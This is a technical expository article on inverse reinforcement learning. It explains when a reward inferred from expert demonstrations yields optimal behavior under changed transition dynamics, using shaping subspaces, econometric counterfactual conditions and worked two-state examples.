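# When a reward learned from demonstrations yields optimal behavior under new transition dynamics

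## What does it mean for a learned reward to transfer, and how can it fail?

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent (the expert) act in an environment and looks for a reward function under which the observed behavior would be the best possible. A reward function is a rule that scores each action in each situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), trace the problem, which predates its name, to a question Rudolf Kalman asked about control systems in 1964 and to economists who began inferring utility functions from choices in the 1970s.

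Copying an expert's actions is simpler than learning a reward, and it is enough if the aim is only to reproduce the expert. The reward matters when the environment changes, because the old actions may then be wrong while the goals stay the same. Economists call this the Lucas critique. People change how they make decisions when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to their past behavior is a poor guide to what they will do under a new policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that the effect of a lower tax cannot be predicted from past data alone. Economists estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then used those preferences to compute what buyers would do under other rates.

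Reusing a learned reward in a new environment assumes that a reward inferred from behavior in the old environment is good enough for the new one. But many different rewards explain the same behavior equally well. After the dynamics change, some of them still predict behavior correctly and others are badly wrong, and we can't tell which are which from the old behavior alone.

### The setting

The standard model is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition law P, also called the dynamics, which gives the probability P(s'|s,a) that the next state is s'. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and its value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts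 in s and follows π.

The occupancy measure of a policy, which is useful for comparing rewards, is the share of discounted time the agent spends on each state-action pair. These shares sum to one, and the expected return is the average reward weighted by them, divided by 1 − γ. Changing the transition law changes which occupancy measures are possible, even if the reward stays the same.

Under plain maximization an optimal agent typically picks a single action in each state, and such behavior carries very little information. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it "explains" any expert. So does a reward of 1 for whatever the expert did and 0 for everything else. Most of the theory therefore assumes entropy regularization: at each step the agent also receives a bonus for randomness, equal to the entropy of its action probabilities times a temperature λ > 0. The problem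 then has exactly one optimal policy, the soft-optimal policy, and three equations describe it:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s') | s,a]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. Every action has some positive probability, and we can tell from the ratio of two actions' probabilities how much better one is than the other. As λ falls to zero, the agent returns to plain maximization. Economists derive the same formulas without an entropy bonus. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent maximizes as usual, and its choices look random only because the observer cannot see some of its momentary preferences.

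In the idealized inverse problem, the observer knows the exact policy π, the transition law, γ and λ, and must infer r. A real observer has only a finite record and must estimate π by counting how often the expert took each action in each state. The idealized version removes this estimation error and so isolates the ambiguity that matters here, which would remain even with unlimited data.

### Which rewards fit one expert

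Part of the answer came from work on the opposite problem, where the reward is known and designers add hints to it so that a learning agent finds good behavior faster. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle-riding program that rode in circles because its designers rewarded progress towards a goal but forgot to penalize moving away from it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, avoid this problem by assigning every state a potential and adding the change in potential to the reward for each move. A round trip then adds nothing to the total reward, apart from the effect of discounting, and the optimal policy stays the same. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also preserves the optimal policy, but they proved that, without further assumptions about the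 environment, any other kind of addition can change it.

Potential shaping adds v(s) − γ E[v(s')] to the reward, for any function v of states. (The 1999 paper uses the opposite sign, which makes no difference since v is arbitrary.) Shaping does not change which policies are optimal, because the added terms telescope in the discounted sum. The −γv(s') from one step cancels the discounted v(s) of the next, so over the whole future only v of the starting state is left, and the agent gets that amount whatever it does.

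For the inverse problem this is bad news, since the observer cannot detect shaping. Cao and colleagues showed exactly how bad. Their representation theorem takes a policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of states whatever. There is then exactly one reward that makes the policy soft-optimal with v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s') | s,a]

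If π is soft-optimal for r and has value v, then taking logarithms in the third equation above gives λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s')] − v(s). Rearranging gives the formula, so no other reward is possible for this π and v. Conversely, if we define r by the formula and try v as the value function, then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the second equation gives λ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the equations. It is the only solution, because the map from one guess at the values to the next shrinks distances by a factor γ, as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Kang credits the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with a 2002 version of the result, stated in terms of discrete choice.

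Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The remaining n numbers, one for each state, are the values v(s), and watching the expert for longer does not determine them.

The shaping terms available under a law P form a linear space, the shaping subspace U_P. Its dimension equals the number of states, because different functions v give different shaping terms. If two functions gave the same term, their difference v would satisfy v(s) = γ E[v(s')] for every state and action. The largest absolute value of v would then be at most γ times itself, so v would be zero. The set of rewards that fit the expert is the true reward plus U_P, so two rewards fit the same expert exactly when their difference lies in U_P. *Towards the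 Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) explains this geometrically by showing that the shaping subspace is perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures, so adding a shaping term cannot change how any two policies compare.

(A warning about notation. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write U_P for the identifiable subspace, which consists of the directions in which demonstrations do carry information. That is close to the reverse of the meaning here: in their paper, shaping terms belong to the directions perpendicular to U_P.)

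If v is the same in every state, the shaping term is a constant. This ambiguity is harmless because adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy under any transition law. A reward is "identified up to a constant" when all the rewards that fit the data differ only by a constant. With two or more states and no restriction on the form of the reward, observing a single expert is never enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

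When v = 0, the formula reduces to r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), which does not depend on the transition law. This reward makes π soft-optimal in the source environment and, by the same theorem, in every other environment with the same states and actions. It fits the expert perfectly, but a soft-optimal agent will keep following the expert's policy however the dynamics change. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume something similar. These methods take action probabilities to be proportional to the exponential of the immediate reward, which treats the demonstrator as myopic.

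### What counts as transfer

Call the environment in which the expert acts the source, and the one in which the learned reward is to be used the target. They share states, actions, discount factor and true reward, and differ in the transition law. The observer picks some reward that fits the source behavior, computes the optimal policy for it in the target, and lets an agent follow that policy. The agent's success depends on the true reward, so the natural measure of failure is transfer regret:

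transfer regret = (best achievable value in the target under the true reward) − (value, under the true reward, of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward)

When the agent is regularized, both values include the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if its transfer regret is at most ε under every law in the set, and exactly transferable if this holds with ε = 0. Villin and colleagues try to reduce the largest transfer regret over a finite list of environments. An earlier definition, from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allows no loss. It calls a reward "disentangled" if the reward gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every law in a set. The paper leaves to future work a version that tolerates some loss.

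These definitions apply to one learned reward at a time. Several rewards may fit the source behavior, and an observer who has only that behavior can't know which one an algorithm will return, so a guarantee has to cover all of them. Exact transfer from a source to a target therefore means that every reward that fits the source behavior has the same optimal policy in the target as the true reward.

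Transfer is a weaker requirement than identifying the reward. A reward identified up to a constant transfers to every target, but a reward can also transfer without being identified this precisely. Suppose a person chooses a snack (the action) each day, and the weather (the state) changes regardless of the choice. The person picks whichever snack is best in today's weather. An observer can fully learn how the snacks compare in each kind of weather, but can never learn how much the person likes rain, because any amount of liking for rain leads to the same choices. If the person moves to a wetter climate, the reward is still known only up to an arbitrary function of the weather, but the observer still predicts the snacks exactly because the missing information doesn't affect any decision there.

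*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) generalizes the distinction by separating the ambiguity that a data source leaves in the reward from the ambiguity that a given use of the reward can tolerate. When that use is transfer to new dynamics, the tolerable ambiguity depends on the target dynamics. For a single expert, the exact condition for transfer compares the shaping subspaces of the source and target transition laws. When the expert's policy is known only approximately, the principal angles between such subspaces give a graded measure of transferability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

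### A failure worked by hand

Transfer can fail completely even with only two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. In the source environment, "stay" keeps the agent where it is and "switch" moves it to the other state. The true reward is 1 for each step that starts in state 1 and 0 otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ = 0.9 and suppose the agent maximizes discounted reward without an entropy bonus.

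The expert switches in state 0 and stays in state 1. From state 1 it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From state 0 it earns nothing on the first step, so it collects 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that chooses the wrong action first and then acts optimally collects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from state 0 and 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 from state 1. In both states the mistake reduces the total discounted reward by 0.9.

We can use those losses as a reward, giving 0 for the right action and −0.9 for the wrong one. This reward is the advantage function, Q(s,a) − V(s), and it plays the same role here as λ log π does for a regularized agent. The expert is optimal for it, since no policy can total more than zero and only the expert's policy reaches zero. The reward therefore fully explains the behavior the observer saw.

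If the two actions then swap effects, "stay" moves the agent to the other state and "switch" leaves it in place.

| State and action | True reward | Learned reward | Next state, old law | Next state, new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stay | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, switch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, switch | 1 | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the learned reward presses "switch" in state 0 and remains there. From state 1 it presses "stay" and moves to state 0. Under the true reward it earns 0 from state 0 and 1 from state 1. The best possible values are still 9 and 10, because an agent that knew the true reward would press the other button in each state. The transfer regret is therefore 9 from either starting state. Learning a reward had no advantage here over imitating the expert's button presses, which would have produced the same result.

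This happens because the difference between the learned and true rewards lies in the shaping subspace of the old law but not in that of the new one. Going down the table, the learned reward minus the true reward is −0.9, 0, −1 and −1.9. Under the old law, these differences are a shaping term with v(0) = −9 and v(1) = −10. For instance, the first row requires v(0) − 0.9 v(0) = −0.9, and the last requires v(1) − 0.9 v(0) = −10 + 8.1 = −1.9. Under the new law, no v satisfies all four rows. The second row now requires 0.1 v(0) = 0, so v(0) = 0. The first row, v(0) − 0.9 v(1) = −0.9, then gives v(1) = 1, but the third, v(1) − 0.9 v(0) = −1, gives v(1) = −1.

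In the 1999 theorem, which holds for every environment, Ng and colleagues reward the agent for the change in potential between the state it leaves and the state it actually reaches, so the reward adjusts when the dynamics change. Shaping can fail to transfer when the reward depends only on state and action, because such a reward has the old destinations built into it. Fu and colleagues make this point with deterministic dynamics. Once an action leads somewhere new, its learned reward still reflects the potential of the state it used to lead to. In the example, a reward of r(s) + 0.9 V(s') − V(s), computed from the state reached, would have transferred without loss. The source data can't distinguish the two versions, because under the old dynamics each action in each state had only one destination.

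Some learned rewards that fit the expert still produce correct behavior under the new dynamics. Suppose we subtract c(V(s) − 0.9 V(s')) from the true reward, where c is between 0 and 1 and s' is the state the action led to under the old dynamics. Setting c = 0 gives the true reward, setting c = 1 gives the advantage function, and every value of c fits the expert. Under the new dynamics, the correct policy earns 9 − 18c from state 0 by this reward, while staying in state 0 forever earns 0. The agent therefore behaves correctly when c is below one half, but its regret is 9 when c is above one half. An algorithm that happened to return c = 0.3 would appear to have learned the task. Exact transfer still fails for this pair of environments because the source behavior doesn't rule out c = 1.

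Entropy regularization makes the failure less severe but does not remove it. At temperature λ = 1, the expert takes the better action with probability 0.71 in both states. With λ log π as the learned reward, the agent keeps those probabilities after the exchange, so it reaches state 1 with probability 0.29 at each step, where 0.71 would be optimal. The regret is 9 × (0.71 − 0.29), or about 3.8. At a general temperature λ, the regret is 9 tanh(0.45/λ), which approaches 9 as λ goes to zero.

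Learning algorithms do find the advantage function in practice, so it is not just a contrived counterexample. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, on random decision processes with 16 states and 4 actions. When the reward could depend on the action, the method recovered a shaped advantage function, and the resulting policy did only marginally better than random choice under a new transition law. When the reward could depend only on the state, as the true reward did in this test, the method recovered the true reward and the new policy was optimal.

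The same pattern appeared in simulated control tasks. In a small maze whose wall moved between training and testing, rewards that could depend on actions led the agent back along the old path, which was now blocked. In another task, a four-legged robot learned to run and then had two legs disabled. With the state-only reward, it learned a new crawling gait and scored 130 on average, while a policy copied from the intact robot scored −59. Training directly on the true reward gave 316, so even the successful transfer fell well short of what was possible. The experiment does not show how much of that gap came from the learned reward and how much from the difficulty of training a policy on it.

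## When does a reward learned from one expert transfer exactly?

For soft-optimal agents, a single test determines whether a learned reward transfers exactly between any two environments. The test comes from applying the representation theorem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* twice, once under the source transition law P and once under the target law P'.

### The general criterion

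By that theorem, two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy under a transition law exactly when their difference lies in the law's shaping subspace. Under P, this picks out the rewards that fit the expert. Under P', it picks out the rewards that lead to the same new behavior. Together these give the criterion:

Transfer is exact if and only if every difference between two rewards that fit the source lies in U_P'.

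Suppose every difference between two fitting rewards lies in U_P'. The true reward fits, so any learned reward differs from it by a shaping term of the target and has the same target policy. Conversely, if every fitting reward has the same target policy as the true one, then any two fitting rewards share a target policy, so their difference lies in U_P'. Since the soft-optimal policy is unique, a learned reward that produces any other policy has positive transfer regret from at least one starting state.

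The criterion also applies when the observer sees several experts or knows something about the form of the reward. This information shrinks the set of possible rewards, but the test on the differences between them stays the same.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that shaping terms are likewise the only additions that preserve the soft-optimal policy in problems with a fixed number of time steps and possibly infinitely many states and actions. They also consider an observer who sees only the expert's trajectories, whereas the criterion above assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy in every state. Trajectories carry no information about state-action pairs that the expert never reaches, so the reward there can take any value. If a room is locked in the source and open in the target, the observer may be unable to predict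 what the agent will do inside.

It also relies on the entropy bonus, which keeps the probability of every action above zero. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that under some other bonuses, such as sparse Tsallis entropy, the rewards that fit an expert generally differ by more than shaping terms.

### One expert and an unrestricted reward

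With one expert and no restriction on the state-action reward, the differences between fitting rewards fill the whole of U_P. The criterion then requires U_P to lie inside U_P'. Both subspaces have dimension n, the number of states, so one can contain the other only if they are equal. The condition for exact transfer is therefore

U_P = U_P'

This condition depends only on the two transition laws and the discount factor, so anyone who knows these can check it before collecting demonstrations. One way is to build a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and 2n columns, where the first n columns span U_P and the other n span U_P'. The subspaces are equal exactly when the matrix has rank n. The condition is symmetric, so if rewards transfer exactly from P to P', they also transfer exactly from P' to P.

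If the subspaces U_P and U_P' differ, the only fitting rewards that give the right target policy are those that equal the true reward plus an element of both subspaces. These form a set of lower dimension than the set of all fitting rewards, so a fitting reward picked at random gives a wrong policy with probability one. The policy may be only slightly wrong, in which case the regret is small.

When the condition holds, even the reward λ log π, which leads to the expert's policy π in every environment, must produce an optimal policy in the target, so π must still be optimal there. A reward learned from one expert, with no restriction on its form, therefore transfers exactly only to dynamics under which the expert would not change its behavior, and copying the expert would work just as well in those environments.

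Exact transfer from one expert is harder when rewards can depend on the state reached, r(s,a,s'), because it then requires P' = P. Suppose some action a in some state s has different next-state probabilities under P and P'. Then some function of s' has expectation 0 under P and 1 under P'. Adding this function to the reward for that state-action pair changes nothing in the source. In the target, it raises the expected reward of a in s by 1 and no other expected reward, which changes the policy as long as the agent has at least two actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that data with this kind of ambiguity cannot guarantee transfer to a different environment.

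### The econometric form of the condition

Economists found the single-expert condition independently while studying which policy predictions they could trust. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe repeated choices among a few options, such as a firm's yearly decision whether to stay in a market. A random shock to each action's payoff represents momentary preferences that the researcher cannot observe. An action's conditional choice probability is the probability that the decision-maker takes it, given only what the researcher can observe. Rawat and Rust show that if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale λ, these probabilities equal the soft-optimal policy π(a|s) at temperature λ.

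For each action a, let r_a be the list of its rewards in all n states, and let P_a be the n × n matrix of its transition probabilities. The equations for a soft-optimal policy then give

r_a = (I − γP_a)V + λ log π_a

where I is the identity matrix. Choose any action J as a reference. Its version of the equation can be solved for V, because I − γP_J is invertible when γ is below 1. Substituting that V into the equations for the other actions gives

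r_a = A_a r_J + b_a

A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)^(-1)

b_a = λ(log π_a − A_a log π_J)

A researcher can estimate A_a and b_a from data on states and choices. The vector r_J remains unknown, and any value of it fits the data equally well. This is the free payoff vector. Its n entries carry the same freedom as the n values v(s) in the representation theorem. Applied researchers usually remove the freedom with a normalization, often by setting r_J to zero. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, point out that any other set of restrictions that pins down the rewards also amounts to choosing r_J. (They write β for γ and F_a for P_a.)

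A counterfactual is a prediction of behavior after a change. Economists call it identified when every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction, which for a change in transitions is the same thing as exact transfer. Suppose the transition law becomes P' and the rewards stay as they were. The new choice probabilities π' satisfy an equation of the same form, with matrices A'_a and a function b'_a(π') in place of A_a and b_a. Setting the two expressions for r_a equal gives

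b'_a(π') = b_a + (A_a − A'_a) r_J

The new behavior can depend on the free vector only through the last term. To find out whether it does, differentiate both sides with respect to r_J, with the equations for all actions other than J stacked together:

(derivative of b' with respect to π') × (derivative of π' with respect to r_J) = A − A'

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the first matrix on the left is always invertible. By the implicit function theorem, π' is then a smooth function of r_J, and its derivative is zero exactly when A = A'. If the derivative is zero for every r_J, the prediction never changes. So the data identify behavior after a change in transitions if and only if

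(I − γP'_a)(I − γP'_J)^(-1) = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)^(-1) for every action a

Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki, and separately Andriy Norets and Xun Tang, first proved results of this kind in 2014. The 2021 paper puts the condition in this form and extends the method to almost any change in the model. Its argument holds for any known, continuous shock distribution that gives every range of values some probability, not only the Gumbel, so it covers agents whose choice probabilities do not follow the soft-optimal formula.

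This condition is the same as U_P = U_P'. A shaping term's entries for action a form the vector (I − γP_a)v. Let w = (I − γP_J)v be the entries for the reference action J. Because I − γP_J is invertible, w runs over all vectors as v does, and the entries for any other action a are A_a w. So if A_a = A'_a for every a, the two laws produce the same shaping terms. Conversely, if U_P = U_P', the shaping term with entries w for J must be the same under both laws, so A_a w = A'_a w for all w and the matrices agree. The argument works for any choice of J.

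### Which new transition laws qualify

The condition A_a = A'_a says that I − γP'_a equals I − γP_a times a matrix M that is the same for every action. Writing M as I − γW and solving for the new law gives, for 0 < γ < 1,

P'_a = P_a + (I − γP_a)W for every action a

The rows of each P'_a must sum to one, so the rows of W must sum to zero. The entries of each P'_a must also be nonnegative. The reward transfers exactly to a new law if and only if that law comes from a W that meets both requirements.

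Subtracting the formula for one action from the formula for another shows what such a change does:

P'_a − P'_b = (P_a − P_b)(I − γW)

For the reward to transfer exactly, the same matrix W must transform all the differences between actions, which let an agent steer. The drift that the actions share must also change as W determines.

For an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b, take γ = 0.9 and

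P_a = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.3, 0.7]]

P_b = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.6, 0.4]]

W = [[0.2, −0.2], [0.1, −0.1]]

Each row gives the probabilities of moving to states 0 and 1 from one starting state. The formula gives

P'_a = [[0.838, 0.162], [0.283, 0.717]]

P'_b = [[0.565, 0.435], [0.556, 0.444]]

Both are valid probability matrices. With action a as the reference, A_b under both the old and new laws is [[1.491, −0.491], [−0.491, 1.491]], so the condition holds.

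Suppose the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the temperature is 1. Under the old dynamics, the better action in each state raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.3. Under the new dynamics, it raises that chance by only 0.273, so the agent has 9% less influence over its next state. But the value of state 1 now exceeds that of state 0 by 1.34, up from 1.22, because the new drift makes the agent more likely to stay in its current state. These two effects cancel exactly, so under both dynamics the agent chooses action a with probability 0.42 in state 0 and 0.58 in state 1. With any other reward, the probabilities would be different but the effects would still cancel.

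### Why such changes are rare

If every transition probability in the source is positive, any sufficiently small W gives a valid new law, so exact transfer to changed dynamics is possible. But few changes have the required form. With n states and k actions, a transition law has kn(n − 1) free parameters, while W has only n(n − 1). For 10 states and 4 actions, these counts are 360 and 90. A new law chosen at random from all possible laws has probability zero of having this form.

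The same count explains two results that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite from the 2023 paper. Without restrictions on the reward, a reward learned from one expert cannot transfer exactly to every law in a neighborhood of the source law, however small the neighborhood. Exact transfer to any full-dimensional set of laws requires identifying the reward up to a constant. One expert never provides enough information to do this, but Villin and colleagues note that demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics can make transfer possible.

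Real changes in dynamics often rule out exact transfer from one expert because they leave at least one action unchanged. If action a works exactly as before, exact transfer requires (I − γP_a)W = 0. Since I − γP_a is invertible, W must be zero, so no other action can have changed either. For example, a reward learned from one expert cannot transfer exactly to a robot that has lost power in one motor but can still stand still as before.

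In some environments, no other transition law satisfies the condition. Suppose that for any states s and x, including s = x, an agent starting in s can guarantee that it never enters x at any later step. Let w be the column of W that belongs to x. If an action never led from s to x, its new probability of doing so is w(s) − γ E[w(s')], with the expectation taken under the old law. This can't be negative, so w(s) ≥ γ E[w(s')]. Applying the inequality at each step of a route that avoids x shows that w(s) is at least γᵗ times the expected value of w after t steps. This bound shrinks to zero as t grows, so every entry of W is at least zero. Since the rows sum to zero, W is zero. Examples include the two-state environment with "stay" and "switch" and any deterministic maze in which the agent can stand still and every cell has an exit.

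Economists often want to simulate changes that fail the test, such as a rise in demand volatility. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that the data do not identify predictions about such changes when payoffs are unrestricted, but do identify them in most published examples if payoffs have the form those researchers assumed.

### Changing the discount factor, and actions that do not affect the state

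A change in patience raises the same problem as a change in dynamics. Kalouptsidi and colleagues mention a study of the market for LCD televisions that simulated consumers who ignore the future altogether. Such predictions must pass the same test, with the new discount factor γ' in place of γ in the new matrices. If the transition law stays the same, the old matrix minus the new one is

(γ' − γ)(P_a − P_J)(I − γP_J)^(-1)(I − γ'P_J)^(-1)

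The last two factors are invertible, so the difference is zero only if P_a = P_J. Prediction is therefore exact only if every action has the same effect on the next state, in which case the agent has no reason to look ahead. In the numerical example, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 under the old law reduces the true probability of choosing a in state 1 from 0.58 to 0.54. An observer who used log π as the reward would still predict 0.58.

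When actions do not affect the next state, every A_a is the identity matrix. The test then requires only that actions have no effect on the next state in the target either, so the common transition law can change in any way. The predictions about snacks and weather therefore still hold if the climate changes. They would fail if the person gained some control over the weather, for example by travelling, because the unknown liking for rain would then affect the decision.

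### Changes that one expert's reward can predict

A learned reward is more useful when the dynamics stay fixed and something else changes. If a researcher adds a known amount g(s,a) to the reward, every fitting reward predicts the same new behavior, because each still differs from the true reward only by a shaping term under those dynamics. This behavior can differ from the expert's old behavior. In the example, under the original dynamics, adding a bonus of 1 for each choice of a raises the probability of a from 0.42 to 0.65 in state 0 and from 0.58 to 0.80 in state 1. An observer can predict these new probabilities by adding the bonus to log π and solving for the soft-optimal policy, but not by copying the expert.

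The same reasoning applies when the temperature changes, or when an action is removed and the remaining actions keep their transition probabilities. Removing an action can also make some states impossible. In a model of market entry, for example, the state may record what the firm did last year. Whether the prediction is still exact then generally depends on how the probability of reaching those states is reassigned among the remaining ones.

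Exact transfer can fail when a change scales an unknown part of the reward. For a new reward r'_a = H_a r_a + g_a, where H_a is a known matrix, Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the data identify behavior if and only if H_a A_a = A'_a H_J for every a. This condition depends on H_a but not on the added amount g_a, so a subsidy that covers a fixed percentage of an unknown cost usually fails to meet it. They compared two models of how American farmers choose between crops and other uses of land. One set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero, and the other inferred those costs from land prices. The data identify how land use would respond in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns, and the models agreed on that response. The data do not identify the response to a fertilizer tax, modeled as an increase in the cost of replanting, and the models predicted changes in opposite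 directions.

### Predicting welfare as well as behavior

Policymakers often care about whether people will be better off, which a correct prediction of behavior does not settle. The natural measure is the change in the value function, V' − V. Proposition 9 of the 2021 paper gives two conditions that are together sufficient to identify it. For a change in transitions alone, the first is the familiar A_a = A'_a, and the second is

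(I − γP'_J)(I − γP_J)^(-1) = I

The second condition means P'_J = P_J, so the reference action's transition probabilities must stay the same. Together, the two conditions rule out any change to the other actions' transitions as well.

For soft-optimal agents, it is easy to see why nothing weaker will do. Under a law that satisfies the behavioral condition, the reward and the policy both stay the same, so (I − γP'_a)V' = (I − γP_a)V. Since I − γP'_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γW), it follows that V = (I − γW)V', and the change in value is

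V' − V = γWV'

The observed behavior does not constrain V', so this expression has a single value only if W is zero. If the law fails the behavioral condition, the data do not identify the change in welfare either, because Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that welfare is identified only if behavior is. Without a restriction on the reward, one expert's behavior therefore never determines the welfare effect of a change in dynamics.

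In the numerical example, three rewards predict the agent's choices under the new law exactly but disagree about how the change affects its value. Under the true reward, the agent's value falls by 0.24 from state 0 and by 0.12 from state 1. With log π as the reward, the values are zero before and after, so an observer would conclude that the change does not harm the agent. Under a third reward, which fits the same behavior but gives state 0 the higher value, the agent gains.

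## What do experts in several environments add?

A reward learned from one expert transfers exactly only to environments where the expert would behave as before. If the observer also sees an expert with the same reward in a second environment, then for most pairs of environments the two experts are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The learned reward then transfers to any dynamics. Even when two experts are not enough, the learned reward may still yield optimal behavior in some target environments.

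### How a second expert shrinks the ambiguity

Suppose expert 1 acts under transition law P₁ with discount factor γ₁, expert 2 acts under P₂ with γ₂, and both are soft-optimal for the same reward r at the same known temperature. Let U₁ and U₂ be the corresponding shaping subspaces, which depend on both the transition laws and the discount factors. The rewards that fit expert i are r plus any element of Uᵢ. Adding expert 2 therefore shrinks the ambiguity in r from U₁ to U₁ ∩ U₂, the set of terms that count as shaping in both environments.

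This intersection always contains the constants, which no number of experts can remove.

The environment with "stay" and "switch" shows how the intersection can shrink to the constants alone. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The expert takes the better action with probability 0.71 in each state, so the log-probabilities of the two actions differ by 0.9. With this expert alone, the observer can't determine d₁, the value of state 1 minus the value of state 0. Now add a second expert in the environment where the two buttons have swapped effects, and let d₂ be the same difference there. The representation theorem gives a formula for the reward from each expert, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. Subtracting the equations for one state from those for the other leaves

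1.9 d₂ − 0.1 d₁ = 1.8 (from "stay")

1.9 d₁ − 0.1 d₂ = 1.8 (from "switch")

The only solution is d₁ = d₂ = 1. With these values, either formula gives a reward that is 1 higher in state 1 than in state 0, whichever button the agent presses, which matches the true reward up to a constant.

A second expert also lets us test whether the experts share a reward. One expert isn't enough, because the reward λ log π fits any single policy that gives every action positive probability. With 100 states and 4 actions, two policies contain 600 free numbers, while a reward has only 399 once we ignore the constant, so most pairs of policies fit no common reward. The identification theorem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* covers this case, stating that a reward consistent with both experts either does not exist or is unique up to a constant. With real data, estimation error also produces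 some disagreement, so a small mismatch doesn't prove that the experts have different rewards.

### When two experts identify the reward

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[w₁(s') | s,a] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[w₂(s') | s,a] for all s and a

holds only when at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. (E₁ and E₂ are expectations under the two transition laws.) Each side is a shaping term, so the condition means that U₁ and U₂ have only the constants in common. If one function is constant, the other must be too. When w₁ = c, the right-hand side has to equal (1 − γ₁)c everywhere, and the only function that achieves this is w₂ = (1 − γ₁)c/(1 − γ₂).

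Since the definition refers to all possible functions, it is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent rank condition. Let P₁(a) and P₂(a) be the n × n matrices of transition probabilities for action a, and stack the blocks

[ I − γ₁P₁(a), I − γ₂P₂(a) ]

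for all k actions. This gives a matrix M₁₂ with nk rows and 2n columns. Their Theorem 3 states that two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

rank M₁₂ = 2n − 1

To see why, apply M₁₂ to the pair (w₁, −w₂). The result is the difference between the two shaping terms, so it is zero exactly when the terms are equal. Each shaping term comes from only one w₁ and only one w₂, so the pairs that give zero form a space of the same dimension as U₁ ∩ U₂. Therefore

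rank M₁₂ = 2n − dim(U₁ ∩ U₂)

The rank is 2n − 1 exactly when the intersection has dimension 1 and contains only the constants.

The rank of the same matrix also determines whether a reward learned from expert 1 alone would transfer to environment 2. Exact transfer requires the lowest possible rank, n, whereas identifying the reward requires the highest, 2n − 1. If the rank is n, the two experts behave identically, so a second environment to which the reward already transfers adds no information about it.

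Each further expert restricts the remaining ambiguity to the part that also lies in that expert's shaping subspace. For m experts, a larger matrix with mn columns must have rank mn − 1. Villin and colleagues describe the same process in terms of the directions that demonstrations identify. Their joint identifiable subspace is the sum of the identifiable subspaces of the individual environments. When the agent can reach every state, it consists of the directions perpendicular to the intersection of the shaping subspaces, so it grows as that intersection shrinks.

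Two experts are usually enough. Rolland and colleagues generated random transition laws with 18 states and 5 actions, the sizes Cao and co-authors had used in an experiment. The rank was 35, the required value, in all 100 trials. The theory predicts this. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that pairs of laws that pass the test are dense, so there is one arbitrarily close to any pair that fails. The proof uses determinants, which are polynomials in the transition probabilities. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen pair fails with probability zero.

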